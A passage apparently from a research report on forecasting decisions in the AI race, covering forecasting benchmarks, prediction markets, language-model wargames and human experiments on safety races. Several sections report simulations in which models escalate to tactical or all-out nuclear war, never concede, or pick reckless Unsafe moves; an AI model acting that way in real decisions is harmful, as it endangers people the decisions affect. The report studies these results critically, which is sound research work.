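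Bots have also done well on the ForecastBench benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several are statistically level with superforecasters, although the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. On questions from forecasting platforms, however, the bots could see the current market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. If an active market covers a question about the AI race, its price may therefore be hard to beat.

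Bots are most useful where no such market exists. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot could answer hundreds of questions about a single ministry in Beijing. But questions like "If Anthropic pauses, will OpenAI?" call for conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the things researchers still need to test.

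### Few scores for decisions

None of these figures shows how well people forecast what AI companies and governments will decide. Some tournament questions cover such decisions, including one mentioned in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* on whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March 2026. But Metaculus breaks down the scores by question format and not by subject, so its averages combine the OpenAI question with questions on other subjects, such as Tesla's deliveries.

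The AI questions from the 2022 tournament that now have known answers were about benchmarks and other signs of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, has also asked about hiring and data centre construction. These depend on companies' choices, but forecasting total construction is very different from forecasting one chief executive's decision. Separate scores for forecasts of pauses, model releases or export rules are rarely published. The Good Judgment Project is still the best large test of forecasting political decisions, but it covered ordinary geopolitics between 2011 and 2015.

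The caution that hurt superforecasters' predictions of AI progress may help them predict what companies and governments will do, because in most months no company pauses and no government signs a treaty. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. But someone who underestimates AI will probably also be late to expect the decisions it provokes. A forecaster who thought in 2025 that AI was decades from solving famous mathematical problems had little reason to expect companies to slow down a year later out of fear of their own models.

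### Thin markets and insiders

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30% chance that the event will happen. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price in a busy market therefore combines what many people know, and those who are most confident in their information can bet the most.

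A question about one company's training schedule may attract few traders. If $2,000 can push the price from 20 to 40 cents, a company that wants its rivals to expect a pause can cheaply create that impression.

Low prices can mislead even without manipulation. Suppose a contract on a US–Chinese AI treaty within a year costs 4 cents, although the treaty has no chance. A trader who bets against it has to tie up 96 cents for a year to earn 4, a return of about 4.2%. Unless the platform pays interest, a savings account might pay as much, so traders have little reason to correct the price. An analyst shouldn't treat the 4-cent price as evidence that a treaty is possible.

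Employees of an AI company may know about a pause weeks before the public does. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN on a similar problem in politics, where campaign staff already know the answers to some of the questions people bet on. US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading after the employee won more than $1 million on the platform Polymarket, according to Hively's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026). ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) describes an investigation by another platform, Kalshi, into a handful of small bets.

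Insiders make prices more accurate, but they also take money from other traders, who may then quit. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) covers the platforms' efforts to keep insiders out. Without insiders, prices will contain less of the private information that matters most for predicting a secretive company. If insiders keep trading, a sudden jump in the price may give rivals a few days' warning of a pause, though rivals will have trouble telling an insider from a bluffer.

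### What counts as a pause?

Anthropic put off training its next model in November 2026. Traders could argue for weeks over whether this counted as pausing AI development or only as delaying one model. Alexander complains that people on forecasting platforms exploit such gaps in the rules, so a trader who correctly forecasts what a company will do can still lose money.

When a prediction is loosely worded, its score depends heavily on the grader's judgment. The State of AI Report, whose writers grade their own predictions, predicted that a major AI lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the US administration. The writers counted this as correct because Poolside and Nvidia released models and Reflection committed to doing so. A stricter grader might ask whether Poolside is a major lab, and how anyone could know that it was trying to win over the administration.

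Even a precisely worded forecast can be impossible to check if the necessary information isn't public, as Open Philanthropy notes. A question on whether a company will *announce* a pause is easy to settle, but it misses a pause the company keeps secret. The analyst has to choose between asking about the announcement, which can be scored, and asking about the pause itself, which matters more to a rival company.

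### Rare decisions

People often underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up. If the chance of a pause is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one pause in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, it has a 46% chance of happening within a year. A forecaster who gives it 5% for the month and 10% for the year is therefore inconsistent, unless a month without the event makes it less likely the next month.

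Rare events also make it hard to tell which forecasters are good. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 8% each month, and one forecaster always says 8% while another always says 2%. The better forecaster would need more than 300 monthly questions, or about 26 years, to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant lead in Brier score.

Organisers can't wait that long, but they can ask about more common decisions at many companies, such as delayed releases, changes to safety policies and responses to new export rules. A forecaster with a good record on these has earned some trust on pauses, but less on how the whole race will end. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so it gave little reason to side with either the optimists or the pessimists.

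## The case for simulating the actors with language models

If Washington never makes Beijing a particular offer, nobody can score a forecast of how Beijing would respond to it. People can role-play the response, but each run needs new players. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can play Beijing hundreds of times at low cost. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that military planners can run many more simulations this way than with people alone.

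Researchers can also change one fact and keep everything else the same. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked a small OpenAI model to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it favoured launching an invasion. Each of the five scenarios included seven facts, such as expected casualties, that could be high or low, and Chupilkin ran each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times. Strong public support raised the model's answer by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23. Heavy costs, such as military deaths, each lowered it by 10 points or less.

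An analyst could do the same for a pause in AI training. Varying six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the rival lets inspectors in, would give 64 versions of the scenario. Running each version 100 times would mean 6,400 runs, which with human role-players would take as much as 6,400 hours of an expert's time, by Green's estimates.

### Setting up a game

The researcher writes a role prompt, which tells the model which actor it is playing and what that actor wants. Each turn, the model receives the state of the world, such as who is ahead and what everyone did last time, and makes a move. If all the players move at once, each has to predict what the others will do, as real rivals must. An adjudicator, such as a program with fixed rules, then works out the results.

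The researcher saves every prompt and answer, so others can trace a surprising result back to the move that caused it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had to rely largely on memory.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

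| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once nuclear weapons were involved, it often went further. Gemini was unpredictable throughout and the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse.

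GPT-5.2 held back and lost every game when the scenario had no deadline, but with a deadline it sometimes escalated suddenly near the end, against opponents that had come to predict restraint. If this carries over to the AI race, telling a model that AGI will arrive in six months could greatly change how it plays a company. But a difference in wins at least this large would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

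In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. Real leaders make concessions, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Any AI treaty would also require concessions, so these models, set up this way, would be a poor guide to whether a treaty is possible.

### A race between AI companies

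Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play companies in a simplified AI race. In each round, a company chooses Safe and advances one step, or chooses Unsafe, advances one and a half steps and earns more that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may lose everything, with probability

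maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds)

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. When it is 60%, a company that wins after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything. The company that loses the race keeps its smaller earnings, however often it chose Unsafe.

Seven models played the version with two companies. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People who had played the same game in an earlier experiment chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

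GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games didn't fit any of the study's eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into just two. An analyst who ran Opus 5 a thousand times would get a very precise answer but miss most of the ways people play. This matters in a race with only a few companies, because a single unusually reckless one could set the pace for the others.

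Only two of the language models, both small ones from OpenAI, played the game with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither showed the steady rise in Unsafe choices that some game-theory models predict as competitors join. But the payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so this is weak evidence against that prediction.

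Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, could follow the game. It stated the rules correctly 97% of the time and gave the correct payoff for a single round every time. But it correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and it got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison didn't take this test, and the larger ones might do much better. Until someone tests them, a move that looks reckless could be a miscalculation.

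### Small changes in wording

The researchers also told Qwen eight stories about a game, keeping the rules and payoffs identical. Depending on the story, it chose Unsafe anywhere from never to about a third of the time. They then replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Compared with a plain description, six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, a difference that no theory of AI companies could explain.

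Descriptions of personality had even larger effects. Replacing the most cautious description of a company's executive with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If an analyst tells a model that Sam Altman loves risk, that description will therefore largely determine the forecast.

Instructions about whom to work with also affect which coalitions the models propose. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated the reactions of companies and governments to the American chip export controls of 2022. By default, none of the 77 coalitions the models proposed included both American and Chinese members. When the prompt asked for a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions included one.

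Simply mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which one simulated party had accepted another's proposal, and replayed them with different prompts. The party took the suggested action 6% of the time when the prompt contained no proposal, 36% when it included the other side's full argument, and 41% when it only listed the action as available. So if an analyst lists "announce a matching pause" among a company's options, that alone may make a pause look more likely.

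The choice of model can matter more than any of this. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 490 stories structured as prisoner's dilemmas, including one about two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. A forecaster who used only one of these two models would have predicted either near-universal restraint or an all-out race.

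An analyst can at least measure these effects by repeating a simulation with several models and wordings. If company B pauses more often after company A does in nearly all versions, that tendency is fairly robust, even if the percentages vary a lot. Chupilkin similarly found that average support for invasion ranged from 2 to 39 out of 100 across models, but that public support and the chance of victory were the main influences in almost all of them.

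### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen military representatives from NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the simulated crisis, Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO players split over whether to keep pushing or hold back.

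The players and four outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent and often recognisably Russian, but too rational. The model never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate, emotional step. This was partly because the designers' prompt penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions without explaining how Vladimir Putin makes decisions. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

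Wolfe suggests giving future models a detailed profile of the leader, including what might provoke a drastic response. This would probably make the game more realistic, but someone would have to know what provokes Putin or Xi Jinping, and an error in the profile would affect every run.

The experts judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible, since there was no real crisis to compare it with. That is a reasonable way to assess a training exercise, but it can't show how often the model would predict Russia's actual moves.

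### Models as referees

A language model can also be the adjudicator. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with an exercise about the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. In one case, a player claims that an action has a 60% chance of success, and the die shows 10. Under the written rules, the player adds 2 and needs at least 9, so the action succeeds. A model free to set its own target sets it at 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the same action fails.

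Epstein had models judge 378 such actions twice, with the same dice rolls. The outcome changed for 3% to 6% of actions when a model started from the rulebook's number and could only adjust it, and for 14% to 16% when it set the number itself. At the higher rate, about six of the 42 actions in each game would turn out differently just because the same model had judged them again.

A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's decisions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so checking the total alone would hide most of these changes.

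Epstein measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct. Still, if a simulated race depends on a few rulings, such as whether a theft of model weights succeeds, the analyst should have the adjudicator decide each one several times.

### Leaders or models?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, part of an exchange in War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games like Payne's teach us about language models and very little about human leaders. They say that the purpose of a wargame is to find out how people with real experience think under pressure, and that a model has no such experience.

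Language models may also escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely get into print. Models simulating AI companies may have a similar problem, since they were trained on executives' essays and interviews but not on those executives' arguments with the board.

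An earlier study gives this suspicion some support. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

League and Dawson (2026) replied with their own game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. So the goals that designers write into a game may explain the escalation better than the text the models were trained on. League and Dawson ran each version only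 a few times and also let the models invent their own moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. They want researchers to calibrate the models and run proper experiments.

Their reply is a good answer to the claim that models always escalate, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a peaceful model may be no better than a warlike one at predicting what people will do. League and Dawson give another reason to study models, which is that officials may increasingly rely on AI for national security decisions. If Chinese and American leaders both consult models in a crisis, a forecaster will also need to know how those models behave.

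Comparisons with people have been mixed. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as American students who had played out four crises, including one over Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, but the study didn't include one. The models justified most of their choices by citing stability and cooperation, unlike the players in Payne's games.

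Panda and Reddie do think models can help people run wargames by writing scenarios, suggesting what an adversary might do and searching the players' notes for patterns. An analyst could also test a role-play on models to find gaps in its description before paying human players.

### Crises that the models have read about

One way to calibrate a simulation is to replay a past crisis and see whether it ends the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that replayed both world wars with language models. But the models' training data included accounts of those wars and their outcomes. A model that correctly "predicts" Germany's decisions in 1914 may be reproducing them from that data. Researchers call this problem contamination.

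Disguising the case, as Green did for his participants, is less reliable with a model trained on much of the internet, because it may recognise a crisis without its output showing this. Le and colleagues withheld everything dated after each policy decision they tested, but some models could still report later events when questioned directly. Their highest score for predicting whether a bill would pass was 96%, but 64% of the bills had been introduced before the models that achieved it finished training.

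*From Script to Stage* (2025) changed the facts of the Cuban missile crisis so that the model couldn't simply copy what happened. In the simulation, Kennedy always took a hard line, and the crisis ended in limited fighting. Because this version of the crisis never took place, there is no way to tell whether that ending was right.

A model trained before the events can't have memorised them. In Le and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, was the only main predictor that clearly met this condition for policies from 2024 onwards. But using such an old model gives up several years of progress. The alternative is to run a current model before the decision, publish its forecast and wait for the outcome, as forecasting tournaments do.

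Even then, the model's training data will contain many predictions about the AI race, including *AI 2027*. A simulated executive who chooses to race might be repeating a popular story about what executives do.

### Scores against real decisions

No one appears to have published a test in which models played the leaders of AI companies or governments and their choices were compared with what the real leaders later decided. Two studies from autumn 2026 come closest.

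Le and colleagues asked language models whether AI policies would help or harm groups such as chipmakers and frontier labs. They used either a single prompt covering all the groups or a separate copy of the model to play each group. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 with the single prompt and 0.65 with separate copies, and the two other models also did better with the single prompt. Letting the copies exchange messages for up to 20 rounds didn't reliably improve the scores.

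This is some evidence against the idea that models will reproduce the success of human role-play, where interaction roughly doubled the hit rate. However, the study tested predictions of who would gain or lose from a policy, not what they would do about it. The answers it counted as correct also came from another language model's reading of published expert analyses.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used records of the board game Diplomacy to test predictions of real people's moves. Seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and the game carries out all the orders at once. Given everyone's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the exact next position 40.5% of the time. This fell to 7.5% when it was given only one player's orders. Simply carrying out that player's orders and assuming everyone else did nothing scored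 7.7%.

The test was strict, because one misplaced army made the whole prediction wrong, and the players couldn't negotiate. But the model often failed to predict what the other side was about to do, which is what a forecaster of the AI race wants to know. Smaller models trained on past games reached about 21%, so training on real decisions helped, but nobody has thousands of records of AI companies deciding whether to pause.

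GPT-6-Sol is much newer than most of the models in this section. Companies have replaced the three models Payne tested, and ChatGPT 4.0 was already old when it played the role of Russia. Google and xAI withdrew two of the models in Cobben and colleagues' study before the researchers could repeat their runs. Payne's description of Claude Sonnet 4 as a calculating hawk may not fit the Claude an analyst would use today. Anyone relying on a simulation should therefore repeat the basic checks with each new model.

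## Do people in a race behave as the models say?

Game theorists expect people in a race to respond to the size of the prize and the chance of disaster. If a reckless move becomes more dangerous and nothing else changes, people should make it less often. Supporters of role-play expect behavior to depend more on how the parties interact, such as who moved first and how the other side replied.

The two views overlap, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also watch each other and respond. But a game theorist thinks the payoffs determine the response, so an analyst who knows the payoffs can predict the response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a simple race where everyone knew the payoffs.

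### A race for two

The experiment used the game that Pham and colleagues later gave to language models, in which a Safe move is worth one step and an Unsafe move one and a half. The main analysis covers 338 people, whom the researchers recruited online and paired at random. Each person ran a company against an anonymous rival and earned these points every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
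|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game again lasted a random number of rounds, with a minimum of five and an average of nine. The winner got 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

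In a short race with a maximum risk of 60%, A opens with Unsafe and B with Safe, and each then copies the other's last move.

| Round | A | B | A's steps so far | B's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 |

If the race ends here, A has 108.4 points but chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so A has a 36% chance of losing them all. A's expected score is about 69 points. B keeps 6.6 points for certain. If the race lasts one more round, B catches up, and each has 59 points and a 30% chance of losing them.

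### Higher risk, same choices

The payoffs give a clear forecast for players who stick to one choice throughout. The table shows one player's expected payoff from a nine-round race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

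When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if they are at least 68% sure that the rival will too, but at 90% they need to be only 3% sure. A forecaster relying on these payoffs would therefore expect much more caution at 90%.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the opposite prediction before collecting any data. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but its results are hard to reconcile with a drop of ten percentage points or more.

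The other registered prediction was that participants' taste for risk would affect their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble they picked didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Choosing Unsafe sometimes makes sense even when the maximum risk is 90%. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds wins the whole prize at a 10% risk. That earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. This helps explain why people didn't avoid Unsafe altogether, but not why they chose it just as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

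Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing these results. The group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups. However, 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was no longer significant. People may well respond to risk when it is very low, but this result is weak evidence that they do.

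### What predicted the next move

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that people made from the second round onwards. They hadn't registered these analyses in advance, so chance findings are more likely.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simplest regression that included the rival's last move, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

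Some of this may not be a response to the rival. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe and the other copies the first player's last move. From the second round on, both choose Unsafe every time, even though the first player ignores the copier. In a regression, the first player's moves would still look like replies to the copier's. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, warn against inferring people's strategies from this kind of regression, because a rival's last move partly depends on the player's own earlier moves.

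The type of regression that the researchers had preregistered also gave a weaker result. It allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and the estimated effect of the rival's last move fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. This version may be too strict, because two players can end up with similar levels by influencing each other. People probably respond to a rival's recklessness, but how strongly is uncertain.

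The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less robust. In the full regression, which controlled for people's first moves, being a step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out the first moves. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

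The effect of being ahead or behind is also hard to separate from habit in this game. Both players move at least one step per round, so a player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. A player who is ahead may keep choosing Unsafe out of habit, which could hide a real tendency to relax when winning.

People who opened with Unsafe also chose it more often later. In the simplest regression, their odds of choosing it were about a third higher, but the link was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once the model also included the rival's last move and the players' positions.

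Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policymakers should try to reduce competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but the experiment can't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival, because everyone in it had one.

### Fitting a model afterwards

To explain the results, the researchers built a model with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe, like B in the short race, and the other with Unsafe, like A.

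The model follows a population of players who sometimes compare their average earnings with someone else's and may switch to that person's strategy. The chance of switching is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is how much more the other strategy earns, and β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. Players occasionally pick a strategy at random instead.

When β is 2, the most profitable strategy takes over. That strategy is always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, opening with Unsafe and then copying when it is 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying when it is 90%. Unsafe play should therefore almost vanish at 90%, but real people chose it more than half the time.

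The model fits best when β is 0.01 and players pick at random 5% of the time. With that β, a player has a 52% chance of switching to a strategy that earns 10 points more, so the best fit assumes that players are almost indifferent to their earnings. Players who chose among the four strategies completely at random would play Unsafe half the time, so coming close to 56% is only weak evidence for the model.

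The researchers also added the strategy that opens with Unsafe because they had seen many people play that way. If people had played differently, the researchers could have added a different strategy and chosen a different β. A forecaster can't adjust a model this way because the decisions being forecast haven't been made yet.

The revised model made one prediction before the data came in, that differences between groups would be clearer at a lower maximum risk. The researchers added the 10% group for that reason, and the result was in the predicted direction. But almost any theory in which people care about risk would have predicted the same. A harder test would be to fix the model's settings now and publish the exact rate of Unsafe play it predicts for a maximum risk of, say, 30%.

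### People learn to follow the payoffs

Each participant in the AI experiment raced only once, which may be why the payoffs mattered so little. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants, most of whom played many games against changing partners. The table shows their estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round at different chances of the game continuing after each round. Theory predicts more cooperation when the game is likely to continue.

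| Game | 10.5% chance of continuing | 89.5% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

The incentive made a difference of about 14 percentage points in people's first game and 61 in their fifteenth. With similar practice, the participants in the AI race experiment might have learned to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90%. Frontier developers have released many models but have never finished a race to AGI, so payoffs may predict their ordinary release decisions better than they predict their behavior in the last months before AGI.

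The older experiments agree with the new one on other points. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no reliable link between risk aversion and cooperation, and people's first choices predicted their later ones. Copying the other player was also common. Few players defected first and then copied, at most 14% in any of the 17 sets of results Dal Bó and Fréchette list.

In the patent-race experiment *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of people pay for research effort in ten races. Tied players put in the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least. Play moved closer to the theoretical prediction in the second half of each session. An earlier patent-race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), found limited support for the theory, and leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

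Followers probably eased off in Kassab and Xie's races because catching up meant paying for more research. In the AI race, by contrast, an Unsafe move was faster and also earned more points straight away. A company that falls behind in AI could give up if catching up would take billions of dollars of chips, but cut its safety tests if it would lose little by doing so. Game theory can explain both reactions. In the model in *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm that falls far enough behind switches to a "crazy" kind of research that could put it in front with a single success.

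Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment in which players could cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finish. This fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which restraint is harder to sustain when AGI looks close.

### From a player to a board

The players in the AI race experiment decided alone, whereas a company board or a cabinet discusses its decisions. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals. The teams cooperated slightly less at first, but learned faster and ended up cooperating more. When teammates disagreed about whether to change course, they kept to the existing plan 87% of the time.

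The teams' messages show that many teams improvised. They often cooperated for a few rounds to see whether the other team would follow, and this was the main reason cooperation grew. A company that pauses alone in the hope that others will join is doing something similar. Statistical methods often classified such teams as copiers, but the messages showed that many of these teams planned to stop cooperating for good if the other side cheated. Forecasters need to distinguish the two because a copier would return to a joint pause as soon as its rival did, while a team that had stopped for good would not.

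*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) found in three large experiments on foreign policy decisions that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour conflict, including taking more risks when facing losses. Discussion therefore doesn't necessarily make groups more careful, and a cabinet that believes its country is losing the AI race could be as tempted to gamble as a single leader. A group's rules may also affect how it acts. In an experiment reported in *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, which varied group size and voting rules, players' behaviour departed from the standard equilibrium but broadly fitted a theory that accounts for how groups vote.

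Companies can also put in writing how they would react to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allows it to relax safeguards if rivals do, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This response is much slower and more conditional than copying a rival's last move, so the size of the effect in the experiment is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do.

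The experiment differs most from an AI race in who suffers from a disaster. In the experiment, only a player who won or tied could have a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and one player always chooses Unsafe. A rival who opens with Safe and then copies that player will finish half a step behind and keep 16.6 points after nine rounds, while the winner can expect only 11.8. Coming second would not protect an AI company from a catastrophe that affected everyone. The experiment is more relevant to risks that a company bears itself, such as lawsuits over a faulty product.

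### A fairer test

The experiment is evidence against forecasts that assume inexperienced people will respond to payoffs as theory predicts. But it gives little direct support to role-play, because the players couldn't negotiate and nobody used role-play to forecast their choices.

A better experiment would let people race many times, make some of them decide in teams, and have a disaster hit both sides. It would also change some moves at random, to separate people's responses to a rival's move from their habits. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, and both players saw the result. In an AI race experiment, this would show how people respond to an Unsafe move that doesn't depend on anything they did earlier. Randomly giving some players a head start would likewise show how people respond to being ahead or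 behind.

Before the experiment, game theorists could publish forecasts based on the payoffs, and role-players could publish theirs based on a few trial groups. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 360 independent participants per group if individuals' choices varied as much as in the 2026 experiment.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists whose careers were at stake in races to work out the structures of molecules. The quality of these structures can be measured objectively. The most promising ones attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which supports the game theorists' view that people rush less when they have less to gain from winning.

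A similar study of AI would need data on how many days each developer spent on safety tests before every release. Researchers could check whether testing time fell after a rival's surprise launch, and whether it fell most for products with the most money at stake. Developers would have to disclose when they started and finished their tests, including for models they decided not to release.

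## Can stand-in players predict real leaders?

The biologists in Hill and Stein's study were racing to advance their own careers, but players in a role-play or wargame have to choose as someone else would, usually someone with more power, more information and more to lose. Green's students stood in for union negotiators, and RAND's players stand in for senior US officials. If leaders choose differently from their stand-ins, even a well-run game will give the wrong forecast.

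Armed forces have played such games for more than a century and later fought some of the wars they had simulated. Four American examples are especially well known.

### Rehearsing the war with Japan

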